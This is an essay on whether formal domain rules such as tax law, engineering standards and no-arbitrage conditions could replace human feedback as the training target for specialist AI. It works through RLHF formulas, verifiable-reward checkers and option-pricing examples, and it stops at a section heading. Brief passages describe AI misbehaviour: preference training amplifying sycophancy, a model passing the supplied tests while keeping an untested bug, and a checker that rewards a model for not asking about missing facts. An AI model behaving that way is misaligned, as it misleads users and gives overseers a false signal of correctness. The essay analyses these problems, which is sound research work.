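# Can formal domain axioms replace human feedback as the alignment target for specialist AI?

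## Alignment targets, human feedback and formal axioms

AI alignment is the field that studies how AI systems should behave and how to make them behave that way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical part (how to get values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values or principles to put there). Developers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have relied heavily on human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, usually by picking the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they picked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the technique to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful, even though nobody can write a formula for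 a helpful answer.

Specialist AI, meaning a system that works in one professional or technical field, looks like a different case because tax advisers, structural engineers and derivatives traders already work under explicit rules, many of which a program can test. The proposal is to align the specialist system to the rules of its field instead of to human judgments. This depends on five conditions, any of which can fail: the rules must cover the field's work, keep their meaning when translated into code, allow reliable checking, be usable for training, and have the authority to settle what counts as right.

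### Target, signal and enforcement

An alignment target is the standard that a system's behaviour should meet. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so the word "aligned" means little until someone specifies what is aligned and which properties it must have. Researchers differ on both. Some mean that a model reliably does the task its developers intended, others that a deployed system does not worsen undesirable social trends, and others that a very capable system does not optimise for something harmful. Using domain rules as the target means checking a system's observable outputs against an external standard. A tax model meets that standard if every return it prepares is lawful, however it behaves outside tax work.

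Even for one user and one task, there are several candidate alignment targets, and they can call for different actions. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A client who types "get my tax bill as low as possible" has given an instruction that fraud would satisfy, but probably intends something lawful and has an unstated interest in avoiding an audit.

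The training signal is the score or comparison used to adjust the model during training, and it serves as a proxy for the target. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between this signal and the target. Its example is a self-driving car whose developers want safe and comfortable driving but cannot express that as a formula, so they train the car to imitate human drivers. But many drivers roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. The imitation score is also an average over mostly routine driving, so one model can score better than another by more accurately predicting how far left or right a person drives in a wide lane, even if it handles a rare hazard far more dangerously.

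Enforcement holds a system to a standard after training, through means such as output filters, audits, a human signature or legal penalties. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes up an earlier distinction between forward alignment, which tries to produce an aligned system through training, and backward alignment, which evaluates and governs the system afterwards. The two can use different standards. For example, a tax firm could train its model on client comparisons and then refuse to file any return that fails a rule check. The rules would help determine what the firm files but would play no part in training the model. Much of what people describe as aligning AI to rules is enforcement of this kind, which is weaker than making the rules the target of training.

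### How preference-based training works

Preference-based training adjusts a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by training on example answers. InstructGPT used about 10,000 of these, by Lambert's count.

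The developers then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to each prompt and a judge marks the best one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong.

Next they fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r$. The usual link between these numbers and the judges' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

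$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as $a$'s score rises above the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not mean "acceptable".

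Finally they optimise the original model against the reward model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited sample of answers, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as the trained model's answers move further from that sample.

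*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution to this problem for a fixed reward model. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 150 of 200 judges prefer $a$ to $b$. The best-fitting scores make the formula return 0.75, which requires $r(a)-r(b)=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, so we can take $r(a)=1.10$ and $r(b)=0$. Suppose the starting model writes $a$ 20% of the time and $b$ 80%. With $\beta=1$, the weight on $a$ becomes $0.2\times 3=0.6$ and the weight on $b$ stays at 0.8, so the trained model writes $a$ about 43% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is 9 and the share of $a$ is about 69%. With $\beta=0.1$, the share is above 99.9%. The same three-to-one majority can therefore produce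 a mild shift or near-certainty, depending on the value of $\beta$, which the developer chooses without input from the judges.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people who rate AI outputs mostly judge whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, as developers ask them to, rather than report what they personally want. Their choices are therefore evidence about those standards. On this account, human feedback is the data from which a model learns an approximation of the alignment target, not the target itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system with a narrow job should be aligned with normative criteria specific to its task.

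That conclusion will appeal to anyone who wants tax law to be the standard for a tax model. It also shows that "replacing human feedback" can mean two things. The more modest is to keep the old target, such as good professional advice, and use rules instead of judges to produce the score. The more ambitious is to make conformity to the rules the target itself, so a conforming output has no other standard to meet. Evidence that rules can replace judges in scoring does not yet show that conforming to the rules is enough.

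### When a program returns the reward

Training a model against a program that checks its answers is now routine. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a deterministic check takes the prompt and the answer and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*). In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and a final answer, and the checker compares that answer with 77. In another, the model is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs the function on a few inputs whose outputs are known.

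The step that disappears is the fitting of a reward model. There is no sample of human choices to generalise from, because the program can score any new answer directly. (Dropping the reward model does not by itself mean dropping human judgement. A method called direct preference optimisation also does without one, but it trains on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers.)

Training with a checker still requires a target. Someone has to decide which tests represent "a correct Fibonacci function", and can choose badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that speeds up a piece of code and passes every supplied test, but leaves a bug on an input that nobody tested. Before this style of training became common, Gabriel argued more generally that when techniques spare the designer from writing principles down, the question of what to align to "simply returns in different guises".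 With a checker, the question becomes why to use this program rather than another.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow one exception, in which the signal and the desired outcome coincide. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides success, both are a valid proof. Much of the appeal of domain rules comes from the hope that bridge design or tax could be made to resemble that case.

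### Formal domain axioms

A formal domain axiom is an explicit rule of a field, written so that a set procedure can in principle decide whether an output conforms to it. The term is looser here than in mathematics, where an axiom is a starting point that nobody has to prove. A filing deadline is an axiom only in the sense that a tax adviser takes it as given. "File within 30 days of the sale" meets the definition because two people with the same dates must reach the same answer. "Take reasonable care" would meet it only if someone replaced it with conditions that a procedure can test.

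The phrase "in principle" also needs care, because a rule can be definite while the program that applies it is unreliable. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined 168 cases in which a rule-based program and a language model disagreed about whether two mathematical answers were the same. Human labels matched the language model's verdict in 94% of them.

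Such axioms differ in what they rest on, and for the replacement question that matters more than the field they come from.

Some domain axioms are mathematical conditions. The best-known example in finance is no-arbitrage, which requires that a set of prices offer no riskless profit for no outlay. If one dealer sells a bond for £95 and another will buy the same bond for £96, anyone can buy from the first, sell to the second and keep £1 (ignoring trading costs). Arithmetic is enough to show that these two prices break the condition.

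Others are enacted rules, such as tax codes and safety regulations. They hold because a body with the authority to make them did so, and that body can change them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of law as an alignment target. A system would follow the rules that would apply to a human actor in its position, so it would not make fraudulent statements when marketing a product. They list design decisions that the instruction to "follow the law" leaves open: which jurisdiction and areas of law apply, how to interpret the law, what level of assurance to require (probabilistic or formally guaranteed), and how to enforce compliance. They call legal alignment a lower bound that complements other approaches, so even they do not offer it as a full replacement.

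Engineering standards combine physics with experience and judgement. For example, a rule may require a beam's calculated strength to exceed the expected load by a stated margin. The calculation comes from physics, while the margin comes from tests, past failures and a committee's judgement. An engineer can calculate from the drawings whether a beam conforms, but not whether the margin is large enough, because that depends on facts about steel, wind and workmanship.

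Formal axioms differ by domain in how they can change or fail. A legislature can reverse a tax rule by a vote, so an output that conformed in March may not conform in April, whereas no vote can change whether two bond prices allow a risk-free profit. A beam can satisfy every clause of its design standard and still fall if the standard rests on a bad assumption.

### Constitutions, rubrics and social-choice axioms

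Other written standards in AI development can look like formal domain axioms. The most familiar is the constitution, a set of principles for a general assistant. In Constitutional AI, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises it, the model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles, and the critiques become the training signal. This reduces human labelling and makes the result depend on the quality of the principles. But a principle such as "prefer the less harmful answer" comes with no procedure for deciding which answer that is, so a model has to make the judgement a human made before. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write constitutions, often opaquely and without enough public input, whereas a statute ideally comes out of a public and accountable process.

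A grading rubric is closer to a set of formal axioms. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular task should contain ("names the relevant exemption", "states the deadline"), and a human or machine grader marks the answer against the list. The items can be quite specific, and some are as checkable as any axiom, but they guide the grader's judgement rather than replace it. Aggarwal and colleagues treat rubric grading as a special case of using a language model as the judge. A rubric also usually applies to one task and rests on the authority of the expert who wrote it, whereas an axiom binds everyone who works in the field.

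Unlike domain axioms, social-choice axioms are conditions on how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Pareto optimality, for instance, requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking must not put B above A. These axioms matter for alignment because preference data usually comes from many judges and has to be merged. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. Earlier work in that setting had shown that even the best linear reward model can break Pareto optimality, which means that an answer both less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher reward. More flexible polynomial reward models can fail in the same way, though the guarantee is restored in the limit if the data evenly covers the space of possible answers. Social-choice axioms constrain only how judgements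 are merged, so a reward model could satisfy all of them and still give a high reward to an unlawful tax return if every judge liked it.

### One tax question, scored twice

A self-employed illustrator in the United States works at the kitchen table, where the family also eats. The table and the floor around it take up a tenth of the rented flat. The illustrator asks a specialist tax assistant whether a tenth of the rent is deductible.

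Under section 280A of the Internal Revenue Code, part of a home qualifies only if the taxpayer uses it exclusively and regularly for business, with narrow exceptions, such as for storing stock. Answer A is yes, with friendly instructions for claiming the tenth. Answer B is no, because the family eats there, with a note that a corner kept only for work could qualify in future.

Suppose 150 of 200 clients prefer A, the same split as in the earlier example, and a rule checker scores an answer 1 if it complies with section 280A and 0 if it doesn't. The model starts out writing A and B equally often, and $\beta=0.5$ in both cases.

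| | Score from client comparisons | Share after training on it | Score from the rule | Share after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (deduct) | 1.10 | 90% | 0 | 12% |
| Answer B (do not deduct) | 0 | 10% | 1 | 88% |

The same model and training method give opposite advice, and the rule is plainly the better guide. Its advantage is partly due to the choice of judges, though. If the firm had asked 200 tax accountants which answer was correct, most would presumably have picked B, and preference-based training would have produced much the same result as the checker. Before the checker could score anything, someone or something also had to extract from the illustrator's message the fact that the family eats at the table.

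The one-word reply "No" would also score 1. Section 280A provides no basis for ranking it below Answer B, though any client could give a reason to.

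## The argument for replacing feedback with axioms

The clients preferred the wrong answer about the kitchen table because they did not know section 280A. People who want axioms to replace feedback usually start from cases like this. They complain that lay raters cannot judge specialist answers, that raters reward agreement and a confident tone, and that experts who could do better are expensive. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

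### The complaint against human feedback

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants could not effectively tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and they found even the model's inaccurate answers about as valid as the doctors'. Training a medical model on these people's comparisons would do little to reward accuracy.

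Hiring experts as raters does not always help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to mental health messages using the same rubric. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, against a usual minimum of 0.40. This measure is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers and 0 when none of it does. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. Through interviews, the researchers traced the gaps to coherent but incompatible approaches to care: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or starting from the person's culture. Averaging the three scores may therefore produce a rating that none of the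 psychiatrists would defend.

Psychiatry might be an unusually hard case, but clinicians who rated diabetes advice in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) agreed no better. A single rater's reliability was 0.272 for overall quality and 0.087 for clinical accuracy, though averaging three raters raised the figure for overall quality to 0.529. Reliability is also low when all the answers are about equally good, so 0.087 need not mean that the clinicians disputed the facts. When physicians marked the correctness of students' clinical answers in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pooling their marks settled most of the labels. Experts seem to agree more on whether an answer is correct than on whether it is a good way to treat someone. This is a problem for the replacement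 argument, because rules are easiest to write where experts already agree, and expert feedback works fairly well there too.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain the mechanism behind the bias towards agreement in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 above every correcting one, training with $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the relative weight on agreement by $e^{0.5/0.5}\approx 2.72$, and the model then agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ it agrees 98% of the time. If correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, training with $\beta=0.5$ cuts agreement to 14%. A small bias in the raters' choices can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, towards whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

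Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Although corrections scored higher on most prompts, a model that had gone through preference-based training was sycophantic more often than the comparison model that had not.

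Some of the bias may come from the models that stand in for people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people favoured sycophantic answers about half the time, whereas language models acting as judges favoured them about 75–85% of the time. Better stand-ins might remove part of the bias without any axioms. But the problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

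A confident tone is hard to measure, but length is easy, and raters tend to favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. Choosing at random would match about 50%, so the bias is real but small.

Cost is the least disputed complaint about human feedback. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling time at up to $500 an hour. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgements from 51 lawyers on 30 legal tasks. This took 242 hours, valued at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. Once built, a rule checker can score another answer for next to nothing. So can a language model acting as judge, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which more than 400 physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

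### The five premises

Bad feedback does not by itself show that axioms would do better. A developer could respond to everything above by choosing better raters, asking them narrower questions or correcting for length. To get from the complaint to replacement, the argument needs five premises:

1. Coverage: the axioms settle which outputs are acceptable.
2. Encoding: people can write the axioms in checkable form without losing anything that matters.
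3. Checking: the checker has the facts it needs to determine whether an output conforms.
4. Training: a system that learns from the check also conforms in cases that nobody checked.
5. Authority: where the axioms and people's preferences disagree, the axioms should win.

If all five hold in some field, a system that learns from the checker will give acceptable answers there, and a rater who dislikes an answer has no standing to overrule it. The more modest replacement, in which rules supply the score but good professional advice remains the target, does not require the rules to have authority. It can also tolerate some gaps in coverage, because people may still step in on cases the rules don't cover.

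Suppose the illustrator stops working at the kitchen table and starts using a 100-square-foot room only for work, in a flat ten times that size that rents for $24,000 a year. US tax law then allows the illustrator to deduct either a tenth of the rent, $2,400, or $5 per square foot under a simplified method, $500. Both are lawful, so a checker that tests only for lawfulness scores both answers as fully correct. If coverage fails in this way, the system can conform perfectly to the axioms and still cost its client most of the deduction.

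*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper, defends coverage, at least for part of the job. Cheng argues that which answer is better depends on endless details of context, whereas the things that can be wrong with an answer form a finite list that people can verify one by one. Each added prohibition removes some bad outputs and never lets an old one back in. With enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, the remaining outputs are approximately acceptable.

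Prohibitions shrink the set of permitted answers without necessarily narrowing it to good ones. Recommending the $500 method breaks no prohibition, and neither does declining to answer. Someone could ban both, but the list would then start to describe good advice, which rules were supposed to be unable to capture. Cheng also assumes that prohibitions are independent, but legal rules often are not. For example, the exclusive-use requirement in section 280A has an exception for storing stock, so whether one clause applies depends on another. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may be hard to formalise this way and would leave them to preference learning.

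The lawyers' judgements in *JudgmentBench* are also evidence about coverage. Yang and colleagues prompted a language model to produce legal work at three levels of quality. The lawyers either marked the work against criteria that legal experts had written for each task or picked the better of two pieces. Rankings based on picking the better piece had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.150 for rankings based on the written criteria, and picking took less than half the time. When better and worse work were compared on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most of the criteria did not separate good work from mediocre work.

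That result is less bad for written criteria than it looks, because the better work was also longer. Lawyers comparing two pieces picked the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time, but after a follow-up that reversed the lengths, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that estimate held across the dataset, removing the effect of length would lower the lawyers' figure to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for the criteria, which has not been corrected for length. Some of the extra length may be real quality, since careful legal work covers more exceptions. Coverage also doesn't require telling excellent work from good work, which is a harder task. A field's axioms could settle which answers are acceptable without ranking them, although clients usually pay for work that is better than acceptable.

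Encoding fails when the program tests something other than the rule. Section 280A requires regular business use but sets no number of days. A program needs a number, so a programmer might choose ten days a month. An illustrator who works in the room for nine long days a month would then fail because of a threshold that isn't in the statute. A system trained on this checker would be aligned to the programmer's rule, and someone who had not read the code could not detect the difference from the system's score or answers.

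Checking can fail even if the code is perfect. If the illustrator writes that the room is only for work, but a relative sleeps there every weekend, the checker applies the right rule to the wrong facts and passes the answer. Training on such a checker could also discourage a model from asking whether anyone else uses the room, because asking can only turn a pass into a fail. A human adviser asks because they care whether the return is lawful, but scoring a model only on the stated facts doesn't reward it for asking.

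A firm can most easily do without the training premise. If the model follows the axioms on its practice cases but violates them on new ones, the firm can run the checker on every answer before it reaches a client and withhold any that fail. This enforcement gives the client most of the protection that a successfully trained model would. It works only if the checker can run at the time of use with the facts of the actual case, so it offers no protection against the undisclosed relative.

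If the axioms lack authority, they become evidence about what to do, and strong enough preferences can outweigh them. This seems plainly wrong for a tax return, because a deduction does not become legal when 150 clients want it. It is less obviously wrong for an industry code of practice that most practitioners consider out of date.

### Role standards and domain-specific superintelligence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the philosophical case for authority. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms. Preferences also change over time, and people often have none about a hard choice, so they see little reason to treat preferences as the final standard. In one of their examples, a survey asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The total measures how much people would enjoy the model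 but does not settle whether it should exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

They propose replacing preferences with standards that fit a system's social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. They also expect practical benefits, because a system has fewer constraints to learn than it would have preferences to infer, and people can argue about a rule without arguing about every detail of the training.

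A role standard is much broader than a formal axiom, though. On their account, a good assistant recognises when a choice is hard and leaves it to the person, and nobody has a set procedure for checking that. They would teach such standards to a model largely through human judgements. Where people have not agreed on a standard, they would consider what people would agree to, which is not written in any law. They think standards should take priority over preferences, but they do not claim that a field's written rules cover its work or that a program can check them.

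Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) come closer to making the whole argument in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. Instead of a single giant general model, the Princeton group proposes "domain-specific superintelligence", in which many small language models each outperform human experts in one field. Much of their case is about energy and cost, but they also expect specialist models to be easier to align, because each can be held to the standards of its own domain.

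Belova and colleagues start with high-quality texts from the field. Software extracts an explicit abstraction from the texts, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about how things are related. Other software follows paths through the graph to generate practice problems with worked solutions, and a small model trains on them. The graph can also score the model's reasoning steps during further training. The researchers describe this as a shift "from human preference to axiomatic correctness". In use, a general model splits a question among several specialists, and a final stage checks the combined answer against, for example, rules on drug interactions or an engineer's design margins.

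The group's earlier work shows more clearly what "axiomatic correctness" means. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) generated 24,000 medical problems from a knowledge graph. In one path through the graph, diabetes can lead to kidney disease, which can cause anaemia. A model that has learned this path can explain why a diabetic patient is anaemic, but the path doesn't specify whether to treat the patient, order another test or wait. The axioms here are facts about medicine rather than rules for practising it, so a model could reason correctly from all of them and still recommend something that no responsible doctor would do. The proposal fills that gap partly with clinical guidelines and partly with people.

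Belova and colleagues' proposal keeps a large role for people. They want their systems to be "recommenders, not deciders", and they require a person to verify any irreversible act, such as cutting a wire, giving a drug or filing a legal motion. They also concede that their best examples, such as DeepMind's systems for Go and formal mathematics, depended on fields that researchers could fully formalise, which is not possible in many others. Someone who fully accepted the claims about coverage and checking would need a person's approval only to assign responsibility. Belova and colleagues' insistence on professional judgement suggests that they do not fully accept both claims.

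Others make weaker claims. Kolt and colleagues treat the law as a minimum standard. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI seek mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, and they rely mainly on encoding and checking.

### Are axioms just feedback from further upstream?

Most axioms are human judgements that somebody wrote down. Congress decided that a home office also used for family dinners does not qualify for a tax deduction, and a committee chose the safety margin for a beam. So a critic can object that axioms only shift human feedback from the people who rate answers to the people who write rules, who can be just as biased or mistaken.

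The technical work gives this objection plenty of support. Dedhia and colleagues could build their medical curriculum because medical experts had already curated the underlying graph. Belova and colleagues expect a new profession of "ontology architects", including physicians and lawyers, who turn their tacit knowledge into explicit structures. In *Thomson* (2026), which describes how to build specialist models, developers get both the criteria for automated judges and the labels for validating those judges from expert annotations. If the experts are inconsistent, neither the criteria nor the labels are reliable. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want formal theories of how to reason about norms, accept that people will ultimately have to evaluate those theories against human judgement.

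The objection is right about where most axioms come from. (No-arbitrage is a partial exception, although someone still has to decide that a pricing model should rule out riskless profits.) But moving the judgement still makes a difference. A rater comparing two finished answers may respond to the length of one or to its agreement with the user, whereas people who settle a general rule in advance have no answers in front of them. The people who drafted section 280A, for example, never saw Answer A, so its friendly tone could not sway them. They also made the judgement once for millions of returns, so it was practical to take more care over it.

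Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction between two sources of sycophancy. A reward model learned from people may favour agreement because it faithfully reproduces their choices, whereas a proof checker or a set of software tests favours agreement only if someone has specified it badly. Both can produce a sycophantic model, but people can inspect and correct a bad specification.

The best reply to the objection is that axioms are more accountable than feedback. A taxpayer can read section 280A, dispute its application in court and vote for candidates who promise to repeal it. Nobody can appeal against an anonymous rater's preference for Answer A, or even find out the reason for it. *JudgmentBench* gives this point limited support. Its written criteria recovered quality poorly, but Yang and colleagues note that people can audit the criteria item by item, which is impossible with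 preferences that a developer has merged into a ranking.

However, this reply supports public procedures rather than formal rules as such. The statute is public, but the ten-day threshold in the tax firm's code may not be, and a client harmed by an undisclosed threshold is no better off than one harmed by a rating. A firm could also name its raters, publish their instructions and reasons, and let clients appeal, which would give its feedback much of the accountability of a statute. Axioms have the advantage where courts, legislatures or professional bodies already maintain the rules and the checker's code is open to the same scrutiny. A company that writes its own rules in private lowers its costs and gets more consistent scores, but it does not gain this kind of legitimacy.

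Replacing feedback with axioms also requires a judgement that experts agree on. The three psychiatrists did not agree on suicide and self-harm. If a developer wrote one of their approaches into a checker, the scores would become perfectly consistent, but the psychiatrists who favour the other approaches would still think that many of the passing answers were wrong.

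## No-arbitrage rules and the choices they leave open

The three psychiatrists disagreed about what good care is, but people who build pricing models do not disagree in that way about no-arbitrage, a mathematical condition that a program can test on any finite set of prices and outcomes. No-arbitrage is therefore a favourable case for the coverage premise, the claim that a field's axioms settle which outputs are acceptable. If the premise fails here, the failure is not due to vague wording or disagreement among experts.

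The bond that one dealer sold for £95 while another was paying £96 offered an arbitrage opportunity. In general, let $V_0$ be the cost of a portfolio today and $V_1(\omega)$ its value tomorrow if outcome $\omega$ occurs. The portfolio is an arbitrage if

$$V_0=0,\qquad V_1(\omega)\ge 0 \text{ for every } \omega,\qquad V_1(\omega)>0 \text{ for at least one possible } \omega.$$

The condition applies to a set of prices taken together. A single price, with nothing to compare it to, cannot break it.

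### From one price to a range of prices

Suppose a share costs 100 today, interest is zero, and tomorrow the share will be worth either 120 or 80. A call option with a strike of 100 gives its owner the right to buy the share for 100 tomorrow. It pays 20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same payoffs without the option by borrowing 40 and buying half a share. The half-share will be worth 60 or 40, which leaves 20 or 0 after the trader repays the loan. This portfolio costs 50 − 40 = 10, so the call must also cost 10. If somebody offers 12 for the call, the trader can sell it, buy the portfolio and keep 2 whether the share rises or falls.

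This argument doesn't depend on the chance that the share will rise. Even if everyone put that chance at 90%, which would make the call's average payoff 18, the call would still have to cost 10 as long as the share cost 100.

The call's right price is its average payoff under a probability $q$ that the share rises, though $q$ isn't a forecast. This $q$ makes the share's average value tomorrow equal its price today: $120q+80(1-q)=100$, which gives $q=\tfrac12$. The call's average payoff is then $\tfrac12\times 20=10$. Economists call $q$ a risk-neutral probability because an investor who believed it and did not care about risk would find the share and cash equally attractive.

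The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing generalises this. In a market with finitely many possible outcomes and zero interest, there is no arbitrage if and only if there are probabilities $q_i>0$, adding up to 1, such that every traded asset satisfies

$$S_0=\sum_i q_i\,S_1(i).$$

Here $S_0$ is the asset's price today and $S_1(i)$ is its value in outcome $i$. Pricing an untraded payoff $X$ at $\sum_i q_i X_i$ then creates no arbitrage. According to the second theorem, every payoff has exactly one such price if and only if there is exactly one set of $q_i$. Such a market is complete, meaning traders can copy any payoff with the assets they already trade. In *The Notion of Arbitrage and Free Lunch in Mathematical Finance*, Schachermayer credits Harrison and Pliska with proving the first theorem for finitely many outcomes in 1981. With continuous trading, the first theorem needs a stronger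 condition that also excludes strategies that come arbitrarily close to a riskless profit.

Now suppose the share can also stay at 100. The two equations become $120q_1+100q_2+80q_3=100$ and $q_1+q_2+q_3=1$. They give $q_1=q_3=q$, where $q$ can take any value strictly between 0 and ½. The call is worth $20q$, so every price strictly between 0 and 10 is free of arbitrage. Both endpoints allow arbitrage. At a price of 10, a trader could sell the call and buy the half-share portfolio, which would break even at 120 and 80 and gain 10 if the share stayed at 100. At a price of 0, a trader could take the call for nothing and gain 20 if the share rose to 120. *Minimum Cost Super-Hedging in a Discrete Time Incomplete Multi-Asset Binomial Market* (2023) finds the same pattern with several shares, where the arbitrage-free prices form an open interval that shrinks to a point when the market is complete.

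Logicians call a set of axioms incomplete if it can express a statement that it neither proves nor refutes. No-arbitrage is incomplete in this sense because it allows the call to cost either 4 or 7. The illustrator's case had the same kind of gap, since home-office deductions of $500 and $2,400 were both lawful. Clearer wording would not close the gap, because nothing in the rule is vague.

The single price of 10 in the first example also depended heavily on the model builder's choice to allow the share only two possible values. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard formula for option prices, gets a single price in a similar way, by assuming that a share's volatility (how much its price tends to move) is constant. The prices of real options with different strikes contradict that assumption.

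### What picks a price, and what picks a portfolio

Other market prices can narrow the range. A call with a strike of 110 pays 10 if the share reaches 120 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 2, then $10q=2$, so $q=0.2$. This extra price completes the market, and the call with a strike of 100 must cost 4. *How fundamental is the one-period trinomial model to European option pricing bounds* (Braouezec, 2017) similarly infers the parameters of a three-outcome model from the quoted prices of heavily traded options.

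But the price of 2 came from people who bought and sold at that level because of what they expected and how much risk they were willing to bear. A pricing model fitted to market quotes needs no raters, but it still depends on human judgements. These are arguably better than a rater's, since the people who made them stood to lose money.

Where no quote exists, the price depends on someone's attitude to risk. Suppose a dealer sells the call for 6 and buys half a share as a partial hedge. The dealer loses 4 if the share moves to 120 or 80, and gains 6 if it stays at 100. With a 60% chance of a move, the dealer breaks even on average. A dealer who dislikes risk will want more than 6, and how much more depends on the dealer. However, the textbook chapter *Incomplete Markets* points out that partial hedging rules out prices outside the range, whatever risk preferences buyers and sellers have.

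No-arbitrage gives even less guidance on what a client should hold. Suppose a client owns the share in the earlier market with two outcomes. The client can do nothing and end up with 120 or 80. Or the client can pay 10 for a put option, the right to sell the share for 100, and end up with 110 or 90. The client can also agree now to sell the share tomorrow for 100, which guarantees 100. Under the risk-neutral probability, all three positions are worth 100 today. A client who owes 90 tomorrow cannot safely do nothing, while a client with ample savings might prefer the chance of 120. *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (2026) describes the same choice for a copper mine worried about falling prices. Whether the mine buys a put, fixes its selling price or does not hedge depends on its attitude towards risk and its view of the future.

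If nobody tells a specialist model the client's attitude to risk, the model will supply one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve language models choose between assets described only by expected return and standard deviation. The models rejected options that were worse on both counts, as any sound rule would require. All were risk averse, but to different degrees, so models from different companies chose different portfolios from the same menu. Moving an option to another place on the list could also change how much a model favoured it.

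Buchanan and Foster then trained an open model to show preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Developers can therefore train a model to match a client's attitude to risk, for instance alongside a hard constraint against arbitrage, but they have to learn that attitude from the client.

### Building the condition into neural pricing models

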